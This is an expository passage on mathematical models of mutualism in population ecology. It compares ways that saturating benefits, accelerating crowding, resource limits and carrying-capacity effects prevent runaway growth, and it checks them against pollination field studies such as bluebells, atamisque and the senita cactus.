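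Maxin, Georgescu and colleagues (2017), in *Global stability of the coexistence equilibrium for a general class of models*, prove a result that covers this case and many others. It uses a quotient for each population: what raises its per-capita growth divided by what limits it. The quotients are evaluated as both populations grow very large with the ratio N₂/N₁ fixed at some value c. If both quotients eventually fall below 1 for some c, the populations stay bounded from every start. If both stay above 1 for some c, populations that start large enough grow without limit.

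For the linear model, the two quotients approach β₁c/α₁ and β₂/(α₂c). A value of c that puts both below 1 exists only if β₁β₂ < α₁α₂, which is the familiar test. If population 1's benefit saturates, its quotient falls to zero for every c, because self-limitation keeps rising while the benefit does not. A large enough c then brings the other quotient below 1, however strong the linear benefit. May's "at least one" therefore holds in general for partners with ordinary self-limitation.

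Maxin and colleagues also show that when facultative partners like these have only one joint equilibrium, they reach it from any positive starting densities. In one of their examples, the plant's carrying capacity rises in proportion to pollinator density without limit, but the pollinator's benefit levels off, which is enough to keep both populations bounded. Mixed pairs like this are probably more realistic than two identical equations, since there is little reason to expect a plant and an insect to have the same benefit curve.

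### Whose density makes the benefit level off

Wright's equations treat both partners as foragers. A plant does not search for bees, though, and the same time budget gives it a different curve. Let P be the density of plants and A the density of pollinators. Each pollinator makes aP/(1 + ahP) visits per unit of time. Multiply by A for the total number of visits and divide by P for the visits that each plant receives:

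aA/(1 + ahP)

Twice as many pollinators bring each plant twice as many visits, so the benefit doesn't level off as pollinators get denser. But it falls as the plants get denser, because the pollinators have to divide their time among more of them. Hale and Valdovinos credit Jorge Soberón and Carlos Martínez del Río with an early pollination model built on this effect, and say that modellers largely abandoned the approach until recently.

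A plant can also run out of flowers. *Numerical responses in resource-based mutualisms* starts from rates that one could measure: how fast the partner produces a resource, how fast the resource decays and how fast consumers take it. That approach gives a meaning even to the "handling time" of a plant. In a simple version, each plant opens p flowers per unit of time, flowers wither at a rate w, and each pollinator uses them up at a rate u. Flowers come and go much faster than plants and insects do, so their density stays close to the level at which losses match production:

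F = pP/(w + uA)

The number of flowers that pollinators use on each plant, uAF/P, is then

puA/(w + uA)

This does level off with pollinator density, at p. It is Wright's curve with a handling time of 1/p, the time a plant takes to open one flower. Each pollinator gets uF = puP/(w + uA), which rises in proportion to plant density but falls as other pollinators take the nectar. Deng similarly changes Holling's derivation so that each predator finds only the prey that the others have left.

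So pollination can produce either pattern, depending on what is scarce. If there are few pollinators and many flowers, the pollinators' time limits the benefit. If pollinators are plentiful, the limit is the number of flowers or of ovules inside them, since an ovule gains nothing from further visits once it has been fertilised. Where both kinds of shortage matter, the benefit depends on both densities, and a common form is N₂/(constant + N₁ + N₂). Hale and Valdovinos trace versions of it to Wells, who considered limits on ovules and on search time, and to Fishman and Hadany, who derived one from the behaviour of individual plants and pollinators. The same applies to seeds that need somewhere to germinate and to animals that need protection from predators.

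Graves and colleagues based their exponential curve for lichens, 1 − e^(−kN), on the assumption that each extra unit of partner density closes a fixed share of the remaining gap between a population's current growth rate and the highest rate it can reach. They did not derive the curve from a time budget. If the highest rate is R, the population cannot stay above R/α.

Graves and colleagues draw their evidence from nitrogen-fixing partnerships. In the lichen genus *Peltigera*, the fungus houses cyanobacteria called *Nostoc*. Fewer than 10% of free-living *Nostoc* form the specialised cells that fix nitrogen when environmental nitrogen is low, compared with more than 20% of those inside the fungus. In some species, over 90% of the nitrogen that *Nostoc* fixes ends up in the fungus. This is a fair reason to put the benefit into the growth rate rather than the carrying capacity, as Graves and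 colleagues do. It doesn't show whether the benefit follows an exponential curve or Holling's, because both rise steeply and then level off.

García-Algarra and colleagues wanted something easier to analyse than Wright's fractions. In their model, partners raise a population's self-limitation as well as its growth rate, which amounts to a benefit of

βN₂(1 − N₁/m)

where m is the density that population 1 approaches when the mutualism is very strong. The benefit is linear in the partner's density, but it shrinks as population 1 grows and disappears at m. For this to describe a mutualism at equilibrium, m has to be higher than the carrying capacity. Otherwise the partner does harm at the density where population 1 would settle alone.

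One of their arguments against Wright's model is weaker than it looks. García-Algarra and colleagues report that it took considerable effort to find parameters for which two obligate partners have both a low-density threshold and a stable equilibrium above it. They used r = −0.1, α = 0.001, a = 0.066, b = 0.2 and h = 1, which puts the threshold at a density of about 26 and the stable equilibrium at about 59. For identical obligate partners whose growth rate alone is −d, both points exist whenever

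√(ab) > √α + √(adh)

With their other parameter values, this behaviour occurs for any b above about 0.193, and they happened to choose a value just above that. Their model may well be more convenient, but the behaviour is not rare in Wright's model.

The next table compares the forms, again for identical partners with r = α = 1. In each form, when both populations are sparse, the benefit rises by 1.2 per unit of partner density.

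| Benefit to population 1 | What limits it | Both settle at |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2N₂/(1 + 0.1N₂) | Time that population 1 spends handling partners | 5 |
| 1.2N₂/(1 + 0.1N₁) | Partners' time, shared among more recipients | 5 |
| 1.2N₂/(1 + 0.1N₁ + 0.1N₂) | Both densities | 3.4 |
| 12(1 − e^(−0.1N₂)) | Shrinking gap to the highest possible growth rate | 7.1 |
| 1.2N₂(1 − 0.1N₁) | Benefit disappears at an own density of 10 | 3.8 |

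All five pairs are bounded and stable, but their densities differ by a factor of two. The first and fourth curves have the same initial slope and maximum, yet they give densities of 5 and 7.1 because the exponential curve approaches its maximum faster. Any of these forms is enough to rule out runaway growth, but predicting a density requires knowing what runs out and so limits the benefit.

### Conclusions that do not depend on the form

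Hale and Valdovinos compared the two-species models of the previous ninety years, leaving out those with migration, age structure or spatial structure. They found that the qualitative outcome is much the same whether a benefit saturates with the partner's density, the recipient's or both. Saturation in one partner gives the same range of outcomes as saturation in both partners. Facultative partners settle at densities above their carrying capacities, however strong the mutualism, and in models without explicit costs they settle without oscillating. If a partner is obligate, a threshold may remain at low density, but pairs above it settle instead of growing without limit.

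Once benefits saturate, strong mutualism can no longer cause runaway growth. Obligate partners still need strong mutualism to outweigh their losses, and a stronger benefit lowers the threshold above which the pair can recover. The linear model's lesson that weak mutualisms are the stable ones therefore does not apply to models with saturation.

These conclusions do depend on where the benefit enters the equation. In all the forms above, it adds to the per-capita growth rate. A partner might instead weaken self-limitation, for example by carrying seeds away from a crowded parent plant, where more of them would die. Take the same saturating curve as before, but subtract it from α:

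dN₁/dt = N₁(1 − [1 − 1.2N₂/(1 + 0.1N₂)]N₁)

For identical partners at equal densities, the per-capita growth rate is now 1 − N + 1.2N²/(1 + 0.1N). This is positive at every density and rises roughly in proportion to N at high densities, so the pair grows without limit, faster than exponentially, whatever density it starts from. The benefit saturates as it did in Wright's model, but its maximum, 12, is far greater than the self-limitation of 1 it offsets, so past a certain partner density, crowding helps the population. Here saturation is certain to prevent runaway growth only if it sets in before the partner has completely cancelled self-limitation.

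Hale and Valdovinos point out that benefits which reduce self-limitation tend to allow unbounded growth unless something else limits it, such as the number of seeds that can germinate. Dean's model, in *A simple model of mutualism* (1983), avoids this because the increase in carrying capacity levels off, and two facultative partners reach a stable equilibrium from any initial densities.

Adding costs to these models also changes the dynamics. Mycorrhizal fungi supply a plant with nutrients and live on its sugars, and in a model by Neuhauser and Fargione they raise the plant's death rate in proportion to their density. The two populations can then oscillate, with shrinking swings, before settling at equilibrium. If the costs saturate too, as in a model by Holland and DeAngelis, the pair can have up to five joint equilibria, and a partner that becomes too abundant can exploit the other until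 both collapse. According to Hale and Valdovinos, some of these models also produce oscillations that never die out. They therefore advise modellers to include explicit costs only when there is a good population-level reason, since a fixed cost can be deducted from the benefit.

The agreement among so many models is a mathematical finding, and field data could still contradict all of them. The models agree partly because most of them share the same basic geometry.

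### How equilibria alternate

Mian and colleagues set out to explain that shared geometry without choosing a formula for the benefit. They assume only that each population has a single, unbroken zero-growth line, that the population grows on one side and shrinks on the other, and that the two lines cross cleanly wherever they meet. They prove that every second equilibrium along a line is a saddle. If each population also limits itself at every density, the equilibria between the saddles are all stable.

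The reason is easiest to see with two mutualists that limit themselves. As in the linear model, a joint equilibrium is stable if population 1's line is steeper than population 2's where they cross. If the lines meet again, they must cross in the opposite direction, so population 2's line is steeper there and the equilibrium is a saddle.

With an S-shaped benefit, such as Holling's type III response, the gain accelerates while partners are rare and levels off as they become common. Suppose identical facultative partners with r = α = 1 get a benefit of 12N²/(50 + N²), which has the same maximum as before. They have three joint equilibria, at densities of about 1.6, 5 and 6.4. The outer two are stable and the middle one is a saddle, so pairs that start at equal densities below 5 settle at 1.6, and those that start above 5 settle at 6.4. Hale and Valdovinos mention such cases as an exception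 to the rule that facultative partners have no threshold. At the lower equilibrium the partners are sparse, but neither species is in danger of extinction.

The alternation extends to equilibria at which only one species survives. If a facultative partner can persist stably alone and the pair can also coexist stably, a saddle must lie between these two states on the facultative partner's zero-growth line. A modeller who finds two stable states on a zero-growth line with no equilibrium between them has therefore missed one.

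Meeting Mian and colleagues' assumptions does not prove that the populations are bounded. The linear model with strong mutualism meets them too, but two facultative partners in it have no joint equilibrium. In another of their examples, two mutualists have a stable equilibrium at moderate densities but grow explosively if they start at high enough densities.

### Why pure mutualism does not produce cycles

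Graves and colleagues prove that mutualists cannot cycle with a short geometric argument. A cycle would be a closed loop on the chart of the two densities, and they consider which way the populations would travel around it.

If two points on the loop have the same N₁, population 2 is denser at the upper one, so population 1 has a higher growth rate there. Population 1 must therefore grow along the top of the loop and shrink along the bottom, which means the loop runs clockwise. Similarly, if two points have the same N₂, population 1 is denser at the one on the right, so population 2 must grow on the right and shrink on the left, which means the loop runs anticlockwise. The loop cannot run in both directions, so it cannot exist. The argument does not assume a particular benefit curve, so it holds for both linear and saturating mutualism.

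Many real partnerships are mutualistic only at some densities. Ants protect a plant, for example, but a large enough colony may harm the plant more than it helps. For such partnerships, the result of Mian and colleagues holds only locally. It rules out limit cycles that stay within some region around an equilibrium where each species helps the other. A cycle may still pass through a mutualistic region, but part of it must lie outside.

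They also prove that there can be no limit cycle if both populations limit themselves at every density, however they affect each other. This is a second proof that Wright's model has no cycles. It also means that a model with cycles needs both harm and a population that does not limit itself at some densities. In their examples, one population grows faster as it becomes denser, at least while it is rare, as can happen when individuals have trouble finding mates.

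One example has the equations

dx/dt = x(13.69 − 0.25(y − 4)² − 0.36x)

dy/dt = y(−9 − 0.04(y − 16)² + x)

Species x always helps species y. Species y helps x until y reaches a density of 4 and harms it above that, but crowding does not start to slow y's own growth until y reaches a density of 16. The two species have a joint equilibrium at a density of about 10.3 each, where y harms x. Densities near this equilibrium move away from it and end up cycling around it. The species are mutualists for part of each cycle and more like predator and prey for the rest.

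Mian and colleagues know of no field evidence for sustained cycles driven by mutualism, but they note that few surveys have tracked mutualists precisely and long enough to detect such cycles.

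## Limiting the density of each population

Wright's model stops runaway growth by capping the benefit a partner can provide, but crowding can also stop it. In the linear model, the benefit from a partner and the harm from crowding within a population both increase linearly with density, so whichever increases faster remains larger however dense the populations become. If the harm from crowding increases faster than linearly, it eventually exceeds any linear benefit.

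### Crowding that accelerates

Moore, Catella and Abbott left the benefit linear and put an exponent, θ, on each population's own density:

dN₁/dt = N₁(r₁ − α₁N₁^θ + β₁N₂)

Population 2 has a matching equation. This is the θ-logistic model, which reduces to the linear model when θ = 1. When θ is above 1, each extra individual lowers the per-capita growth rate by more than the last one did, and when θ is below 1, by less.

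*Predicting the patterns of spatio-temporal signal propagation in complex networks* (2018) uses a similar equation, in which a higher exponent represents competition among larger groups. When θ = 1, the total loss to crowding, αN², is proportional to the number of pairs of individuals that can compete. Hale and Valdovinos associate accelerating crowding with organisms that stay in one place or pass through distinct life stages, such as flowering plants, and decelerating crowding with fast-breeding species.

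With r = α = 1 and β = 1.2, the two populations reached infinity just before time 1.8. If θ is set to 2, they instead each settle at a density of about 1.77, where 1 − N² + 1.2N = 0. Near that density, a population's per-capita growth rate falls by 2N, or about 3.5, per unit of its own density and rises by only 1.2 per unit of its partner's, so disturbances die away.

This limit prevents runaway growth however strong the benefit is. If N is the density of the denser population, its partner's density is at most N. The denser population's per-capita growth rate is therefore at most r + βN − αN², which is negative once N is large enough, so above that density it always shrinks.

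The limit can still be unrealistically high when θ is barely above 1. With θ = 1.1, the pair settles at about 12 when β is 1.2 and at about 1,030 when β is 2. With θ = 2, it settles at about 10 even when β is 10. A very short handling time causes the same problem, because it also bounds the model but can leave the limit too high to be useful.

Hale and Valdovinos report that accelerating crowding in one of the two species can be enough to stop runaway growth. If only population 1 in the example has θ = 2 and population 2 keeps θ = 1, they settle at about 2.4 and 3.8. But whether one species is enough also depends on its partner's exponent. At high densities, population 1 tends towards a level proportional to N₂^(1/θ₁), and population 2 towards one proportional to N₁^(1/θ₂). Combining the two, population 1 tends towards a level proportional to N₁^(1/(θ₁θ₂)). If θ₁θ₂ is above 1, large populations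 shrink back. If it is below 1, they can grow without limit, so an exponent of 2 in one species cannot make up for an exponent of 0.4 in the other, which gives a product of 0.8.

### Crowding that decelerates

Identical partners with r = α = 1 and θ = 0.5 stop growing where 1 − √N + βN = 0. This equation has two solutions when β is between 0 and 0.25 and none when β is above 0.25.

| Benefit coefficient β | Both settle at | Both run away above |
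|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.02 | about 9,800 |
| 0.1 | 1.27 | 79 |
| 0.2 | 1.91 | 13.1 |
| 0.24 | 2.78 | 6.25 |
| above 0.25 | no equilibrium | any density |

The last column applies to populations that start at equal densities. The higher solution is a saddle, as the alternation rule of Mian and colleagues requires. As the benefit gets stronger, the stable density rises and the threshold falls, until they meet at a density of 4 and vanish.

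The linear model's test would pass every row with an equilibrium, since β₁β₂ is below 0.06 and α₁α₂ is 1. It would also ignore r, which now matters. For identical partners with θ = 0.5, an equilibrium exists only if β is at most α²/(4r), so doubling the growth rate halves the largest benefit that allows an equilibrium.

Decelerating crowding also lets mutualism raise densities more, as long as growth stays bounded. Each population would settle at a density of 1 without its partner. With β = 0.2, a partner raises this to 1.10 if θ = 2, 1.25 if θ = 1 and 1.91 if θ = 0.5. When crowding increases slowly with density near the carrying capacity, a small benefit can support many more individuals.

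How seriously to take the runaway depends on where the threshold lies. At β = 0.2 it is 13 times the carrying capacity. Estimates of θ from populations near their carrying capacity provide no evidence that crowding keeps decelerating up to that density, and if it starts to accelerate anywhere along the way, the runaway stops. The threshold is more worrying at β = 0.24 because it is little more than twice the density at which the pair settles.

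### When the partner weakens the limit

So far the partner has left crowding alone. If it relieves crowding instead, as seed carriers do, the simplest model lets each unit of partner density subtract an amount γ from self-limitation:

dN₁/dt = N₁(r₁ − (α₁ − γ₁N₂)N₁)

Unlike β, γ has almost no effect on a rare population, which has little crowding to relieve. With r = α = 1 and γ = 0.2, identical partners stop growing where 1 − N + 0.2N² = 0, which is at N = 1.38 and N = 3.62. Partners that start at equal densities below 3.62 settle at 1.38, and those that start above it run away. With γ above 0.25, they always run away. The quadratic is the same as in the decelerating case, with N in place of √N, so 1.38 and 3.62 are the square roots of the equilibrium densities there, 1.91 and 13.1.

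In this example, the partner cancels a population's self-limitation when the partner's density reaches α/γ = 5. Above that density, crowding helps the population, as in the earlier example with a saturating benefit.

Hale and Valdovinos trace this form to Wolin and Lawlor, who compared several ways in which a mutualist might affect births and deaths. Another of their models avoids the failure by separating the two. Suppose that half of the self-limitation comes from crowded individuals having fewer offspring and half from their dying sooner, and that the partner relieves only the first half. The per-capita growth rate might then be

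1 − 0.5N₁/(1 + N₂) − 0.5N₁

Identical partners settle at √2, or about 1.41. Even if a partner removed the whole effect of crowding on births, the population could not exceed 2, because the effect on deaths would remain. When a mutualist relieves crowding, a modeller therefore has to find out which effects of crowding it cannot reduce.

Wolin and Lawlor concluded that benefits are more stabilising when they act mainly at low density, partly because populations then return to equilibrium faster. Their models had few links to actual mutualisms, and Hale and Valdovinos suspect that this turned ecologists away from an otherwise fruitful approach.

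### Raising the carrying capacity

A partner can also provide habitat. Some symbionts live in their hosts, so more hosts mean a higher carrying capacity for those symbionts. Yukalov, Yukalova and Sornette (2014), in *New Approach to Modeling Symbiosis in Biological and Social Systems*, treat this effect on carrying capacity as the normal case. They argue that Lotka–Volterra equations do not suit symbiosis because symbionts change each other's livelihoods rather than eat each other. They apply the idea to species, firms, and basic and applied science.

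In the simplest version, each unit of partner density adds an amount q to a carrying capacity of 1:

dN₁/dt = N₁(1 − N₁/(1 + q₁N₂))

The zero-growth lines are straight and the populations settle if q₁q₂ is below 1, much as in the linear model, but the runaway is much slower. A population's per-capita growth rate cannot exceed 1, the rate it has when rare, however much room it has. With q = 1.2 for both partners, the rate falls towards 1/6, so each population eventually doubles about every 4.2 units of time. The linear model with β = 1.2 reached infinity in less than half that time. May's phrase "unbounded exponential growth" is accurate for this model, which does not require individuals to reproduce impossibly fast.

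Yukalov and colleagues object to the linear version for a different reason. When one species harms the other, q is negative, so the carrying capacity can fall to zero or below, and the equation breaks down. They therefore replace 1 + qN₂ with the exponential e^(qN₂), which is always positive.

The exponential form was chosen to handle strong interactions, and it fixes the equations for parasites, but it makes strong mutualism less stable because an exponential eventually rises faster than any straight line. With q = 0.2, the linear version settles at 1.25 from any start. The exponential version has a stable point at 1.30 and a threshold at 12.7, above which both populations grow forever. For identical partners, the exponential version has no equilibrium when q is above 1/e, about 0.37. Dean's version, in *A simple model of mutualism*, avoids this problem because each carrying capacity levels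 off.

Neither version of Yukalov and colleagues' model can describe an obligate mutualist, because a rare population always grows at a rate of 1, with or without its partner. This assumption may suit two firms that could each survive alone, but not a plant whose seedlings, however much room they have, die without nitrogen from bacteria.

### A benefit that also increases crowding

In the model of García-Algarra and colleagues, the partner strengthens self-limitation instead of relieving it. Population 1 stops growing at

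N₁ = (r₁ + βN₂)/(α₁ + βN₂/m)

For a facultative mutualist, this is a weighted average of the carrying capacity, r₁/α₁, and the ceiling, m. As the mutualism gets stronger, the weight shifts towards the ceiling. With r = α = 1 and m = 10, identical partners settle at 3.8 when β is 1.2, at 9.3 when β is 12 and at 9.9 when β is 120. A population above both its carrying capacity and m always shrinks, whatever its partner's density.

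This is a stronger guarantee than the θ-logistic model gives, because in that model the density keeps rising with β. But García-Algarra and colleagues assumed the link between benefit and crowding. They reasoned that the effect of mutualism has to saturate and chose the simplest way to make it do so. The ceiling m therefore has to be measured, because the model does not explain what sets it.

At every joint equilibrium that is a saddle, N₁/m₁ + N₂/m₂ is below 1. They state that any joint equilibrium with a sum below 1 is a saddle, but the equilibrium of 3.8 is stable and its sum is 0.77.

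*Prevalence of mutualism in a simple model of microbial co-evolution* (2022) extends the equations to species that harm each other by allowing β to be negative. Because of the built-in limit, harm then reduces self-limitation, and above the density m it increases growth. With β = −1 and the other values unchanged, two competitors that start at equal densities above 19.5 make each other grow without limit. This cannot happen if both species' starting densities and carrying capacities are below m, but it could happen in a simulation that starts from random densities.

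### Limits that come from supply

In all these models, α stands for the resources that run out as a population grows, but the equations don't represent those resources themselves. Cropp and Norbury (2019), in *Carrying capacity*, attribute the failure of the linear model to this shortcut. In that model, two obligate partners either die out or become infinite, a result Cropp and Norbury call the "fail diagram". When the equations include resources explicitly, they find that the equivalent diagram shows a sensible solution. In earlier work, they had objected that nonlinear models of obligate mutualism often depend on carefully chosen functional forms.

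A small closed system shows how resource accounting can do this. Suppose the environment holds 10 units of a nutrient, each unit of population density locks up one unit of it, and the rest is free. Each species can use the free nutrient only with its partner's help, and each loses individuals at a rate of 1:

dN₁/dt = N₁(kN₂(10 − N₁ − N₂) − 1)

For a given amount of free nutrient, the benefit is linear in partner density, and the model has no α. With k = 1, identical partners starting at equal densities die out if they start below 0.10 each and settle at 4.90 each if they start above it. However large k is, they cannot settle above 5 each, because at that density they hold all the nutrient. Conservation of matter therefore limits their growth, and the same equations produce the threshold expected for obligate partners.

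Vet, Gelens and Gonze (2020), in *Mutualistic cross-feeding in microbial systems generates bistability via an Allee effect*, worked this out for two microbes in a chemostat, a stirred tank into which fresh medium flows as fast as the old mixture flows out. Each species needs a substrate from the inflow and a nutrient that the other species makes. In a simplified form, the per-capita growth rate of species 1 is

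r(C − N₁)(E + pN₂ − N₁) − d

C is the density at which all the substrate would be inside cells, and E is the density that the inflow of the cross-fed nutrient alone could support. p is the ratio between the amount of that nutrient the partner makes and the amount species 1 uses, and d is the rate at which the outflow removes cells.

Both C and E follow from what the experimenter puts into the tank and how much of it each cell needs. If p is below 1, the cross-fed nutrient is the scarce one, and with very slow outflow identical partners approach E/(1 − p), or C if that is lower. The first expression has the same form as the linear model's 1/(1 − β). If p is above 1, the substrate runs out, which prevents the runaway growth that the linear model would predict. With r = 1, C = 1, E = 0.1, d = 0.2 and p = 2, the pair can settle at 0.77, but it dies out if both partners start at the same density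 below 0.13. With p = 20, it settles at 0.99.

A limit on supply does not remove the risk of collapse. In a simulation of the full equations, Vet and colleagues raised the outflow rate in steps until both species washed out at 0.24. The species did not recover until the rate was lowered to 0.08. The simplified equation reproduces this pattern but can greatly overestimate the outflow rate at which the species collapse. When growth was already close to levelling off at the nutrient concentrations in the tank, the full model collapsed at a rate about 50% lower than the simplified one predicted.

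Vet and colleagues included the substrate because, without it, two species that each make more nutrient than the other consumes would create matter from nothing. More generally, a limit based on supply works only if the partners need some resource that they cannot increase together. If each unit of population in the closed system brought in another unit of nutrient from outside, the free pool would never shrink and the limit would disappear.

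Some models with "resource" in their name do not get their limit from resource supply. Holland and DeAngelis's model links each species' gains to the resources the other provides, and it is generally stable (*A consumer-resource approach to the density-dependent population dynamics of mutualism*, 2010). But its equations track only the two populations and, as Hale and Valdovinos list them, include a separate self-limitation term.

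### Mutualists that compete at equilibrium

Modelling resources explicitly also changes what an interaction coefficient means. In the closed system, raising k from 0.085 to 1 makes each species better at helping the other, and the density at which they settle rises from 3.1 to 4.9. At the lower equilibrium, one more unit of partner density raises a population's per-capita growth rate by about 0.06. At the higher equilibrium, it lowers the rate by 4.7, because the extra partners reduce growth more by taking up nutrient than they increase it by helping. Each species would still die out without the other, even though the coefficient is now negative.

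*Emergent competition resolves the paradox of stable microbial mutualisms* (Meacock and Mitri, 2026) reports the same reversal in a more detailed model. The model simulates two strains of bacteria in a chemostat. Each strain needs an amino acid that the other releases, and both live on the same carbon source. When production of one amino acid increased, each strain's effect on the other changed from positive to negative, because amino acids were no longer scarce and competition for carbon became more important. The populations still grew larger, and their equilibrium remained stable.

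To obtain these coefficients, Meacock and Mitri considered growth accelerations, the speed at which per-capita growth rates change. In their model, bacteria do not set each other's growth rates directly. They change the concentrations of nutrients, and these changes then speed up or slow down growth. The acceleration of each population is therefore a sum of one term for the inflow and outflow of the tank and one term for each strain, in proportion to its density. At equilibrium the acceleration is zero, which gives an equation of the same form as the Lotka–Volterra one:

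0 = μ + a₁N₁ + a₂N₂

Here μ replaces r, and a₁ and a₂ replace the interaction coefficients. As amino acid production rose, μ went from negative to positive, so populations could be larger even though competition was stronger.

The match is exact at equilibrium, but the coefficients change with the nutrient concentrations, so they cannot predict what happens after a large disturbance. Computing them also usually requires simulating the resources first. Two species can be mutualists even if the coefficient fitted to them near equilibrium is negative, and a model that treats this coefficient as a fixed −α or β would miss the collapse that follows if one of them disappears.

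### Saturation without self-limitation

As the proof for Wright's model implied, saturation does not bound the populations without self-limitation. If the pair whose benefit is 1.2N/(1 + 0.1N) loses its self-limitation, each per-capita growth rate rises towards 13. The densities are finite at any time, but both populations eventually grow exponentially, doubling every 0.05 units of time.

However, Hale and Valdovinos note that a population can do without a self-limitation term if its benefit falls as its own density rises. Suppose an obligate population 1 has a per-capita growth rate of N₂/(1 + N₁) − 0.5, and a facultative population 2 has one of 1 − N₂ + 0.2N₁. Their densities settle at about 1.67 and 1.33. Population 1 has no α, but its members divide a limited service among themselves, so its own density still slows its growth. This works because population 2 limits itself. If neither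 did, the pair would grow exponentially or die out.

Saturation can also stop runaway growth when crowding decelerates, but the partners may settle at an implausibly high density. With θ = 0.5 and the same saturating benefit, they settle at about 150 times their carrying capacity. Combining saturation with accelerating crowding gives much lower densities. *Predicting the patterns of spatio-temporal signal propagation in complex networks* combines them in a per-capita growth rate of 1 − N₁² + N₂/(1 + N₂), and two partners that both follow it settle at a density of 1.25.

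The table compares the combinations for two identical facultative partners, each with r = 1 and a starting density of 1. The benefit initially rises by 1.2 per unit of partner density, and α = 1 in the combinations with self-limitation.

| Benefit | No self-limitation | Linear self-limitation (θ = 1) | Accelerating self-limitation (θ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Faster than exponential; infinite at time 0.6 | Infinite just before time 1.8; would settle if β were below 1 | Both settle at 1.77 |
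| Saturating, with a maximum of 12 | Exponential growth, at a rate that approaches 13 | Both settle at 5 | Both settle at 1.64 |

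## Checking the limits against real mutualisms

Handling time, accelerating crowding and limited supply can each stop runaway growth in a model. To find out which of them operates in a real mutualism, an experimenter needs to vary the partner's density and measure how much each individual gains, and also vary the population's own density and measure how fast it grows. If everything else stays fixed, each limit gives a different pair of curves.

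| What limits growth | Per-capita growth as partner density rises | Per-capita growth as own density rises |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent handling partners | Rises, then levels off | Falls in a straight line |
| Partners' service, shared among recipients | Rises in a straight line, less steeply if recipients are dense | Falls quickly at first, then more slowly |
| Accelerating crowding | Rises in a straight line | Falls more and more steeply |
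| A resource that both species use up | Rises, then levels off or falls | Falls, but adding more of the resource raises it |

A single measurement often fits more than one row of the table. For example, a benefit that levels off as partners become denser fits both the first row and the last.

### Visits to flowers

Morris, Vázquez and Chacoff (2010), in *Benefit and cost curves for typical pollination mutualisms*, varied the number of insect visits to the flowers of three plants: grapefruit (190 flowers) and a desert shrub called atamisque (157) in Argentina, and bluebells (670) in Alaska. They covered branches with mesh bags, opened the bags when new flowers were ready, counted the visits to each tagged flower and closed the bags again. Flowers on branches that were exposed for longer received more visits.

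For grapefruit, they counted the pollen grains on each flower's stigma, the surface that receives pollen. For atamisque they recorded whether the flower set fruit, and for bluebells the number of seeds, which is at most four. They then fitted ten curves to each set of data and compared them with a score that penalises extra parameters. The simplest saturating curve was

p₁ + (p₂ − p₁)(1 − e^(−p₃V))

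where V is the number of visits, p₁ is the success of an unvisited flower, p₂ is the maximum and p₃ sets how quickly the curve levels off. Graves and colleagues used the same shape for lichens. Other curves could rise to a peak and then fall, because visitors also do damage, take nectar that the plant may replace, and sometimes remove pollen that earlier visitors left.

The bluebells clearly followed the simple saturating curve. In atamisque, the chance of setting fruit was low for flowers with one visit or none, highest at eight visits, and zero after ten. The grapefruit data fitted two curves equally well, one that levelled off and one that declined slightly after about eight visits, because few flowers had received that many.

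The bluebell result is the most secure because it has the largest sample and only one curve fitted well. The atamisque flowers came from just five plants, and 18 kinds of insect visited them. Morris and colleagues could not assign visit numbers at random, so the flowers with the most visits also tended to have been exposed the longest. Some of the drop after eight visits might therefore be due to the age of the flowers or the kinds of insect that visited, rather than the number of visits.

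The kind of visitor matters. Bumblebees often rob bluebells by biting a hole at the base of the flower and taking nectar without touching the stigma. Among flowers that received the same number of ordinary visits, robbed ones generally produced fewer seeds. *Density dependent impacts of introduced bees on plants* describes an Australian case in which honeybees replaced nectar-feeding birds that were better pollinators of the shrub *Grevillea barklyana*, and the shrub produced fewer seeds. A benefit curve that counts all visitors together can therefore bend because the mix of visitors changes.

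### Too narrow a range

Ness (2009) noted in *Curvilinear costs and benefits in food-for-protection mutualisms* that ecologists understood in theory why the shape of these curves matters but had not explored which shapes are most common in nature. Morris and colleagues collected the pollination studies they could find and found saturation most often, followed by a straight-line increase over the range of visits or exposure times observed.

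Those straight lines may only be the beginnings of saturating curves. Suppose an experimenter measures the benefit 1.2N/(1 + 0.1N) from the earlier examples, but only at partner densities between 0 and 1. The best straight line through the origin has a slope of about 1.12 and is never more than 0.03 from the true curve, so ordinary scatter in field data would hide the difference. But with r = α = 1, a linear benefit with that slope produces runaway growth, while under the true curve both populations settle at a density of 5.

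More data from the same range would help only if they were extremely precise. The benefit reaches half its maximum at a partner density of 10, so including densities around 10 is much more efficient. A field ecologist who cannot create such densities can rely on the straight line only at low densities.

A peak is just as easy to miss. If Morris and colleagues had stopped at eight visits, they would have seen no decline in atamisque.

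### From a flower to a population

All these curves describe single flowers. A plant with limited water or sugar may fill the seeds of a well-pollinated flower by giving less to its other flowers, so the whole plant can gain less than that flower does. Flowers on the same plant also receive different numbers of visits. Because each extra visit adds fewer seeds on a saturating curve, a plant sets fewer seeds if half its flowers get eight visits and half get none than if every flower gets four.

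More seeds may not produce more plants either. Suppose that seeds fall at random on a fixed number of sites, each with room for one plant. An average of three seeds per site leaves about 5% of the sites empty, and an average of six leaves about 0.25% empty. Doubling every plant's seed output therefore adds only about 5% to the population. The shortage of sites would prevent runaway growth even if extra visits added seeds without limit.

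So the bluebell data show that one step in the chain from pollinators to plants saturates, but not that this step limits the number of bluebells. Showing that would take an experiment that changes pollinator density for whole populations and follows the plants long enough to count the next generation.

### When the pollinator eats the seeds

The senita cactus depends on a moth that pollinates its flowers and lays eggs in them. Each surviving larva eats developing seeds, and the cactus loses the fruit. In *Population Dynamics and Mutualism*, Holland, DeAngelis and Bronstein (2002) derived benefit and cost curves from this natural history instead of measuring them.

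Let x be the number of moths per flower. If moths search at random, the fraction of flowers that they pollinate is 1 − e^(−4x), with the search rate that Holland and colleagues used in their examples. The fraction that then lose their fruit to larvae is 1 − e^(−2x), which rises more slowly because many eggs and young larvae die. What remains for the cactus, before any other losses, is

e^(−2x) − e^(−4x)

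This peaks at 25% of flowers when there is about one moth for every three flowers, then falls towards zero as moths become more numerous. The benefit and the cost both saturate, but the cost catches up with the benefit. An ecologist who measured only pollination would find an ordinary saturating curve and miss the danger that too many moths pose to the cactus.

The danger depends on how the moths distribute their eggs. If they lay eggs at random, some fruit escape even when moths are common, and the model has a stable equilibrium. But field observations had shown that senita moths spread their eggs evenly. When Holland and colleagues put this into the model, the stable equilibrium disappeared unless the moths' death rate was exceptionally high. Otherwise, the moths multiplied until their larvae destroyed all the fruit, and first the cactus and then the moths died out.

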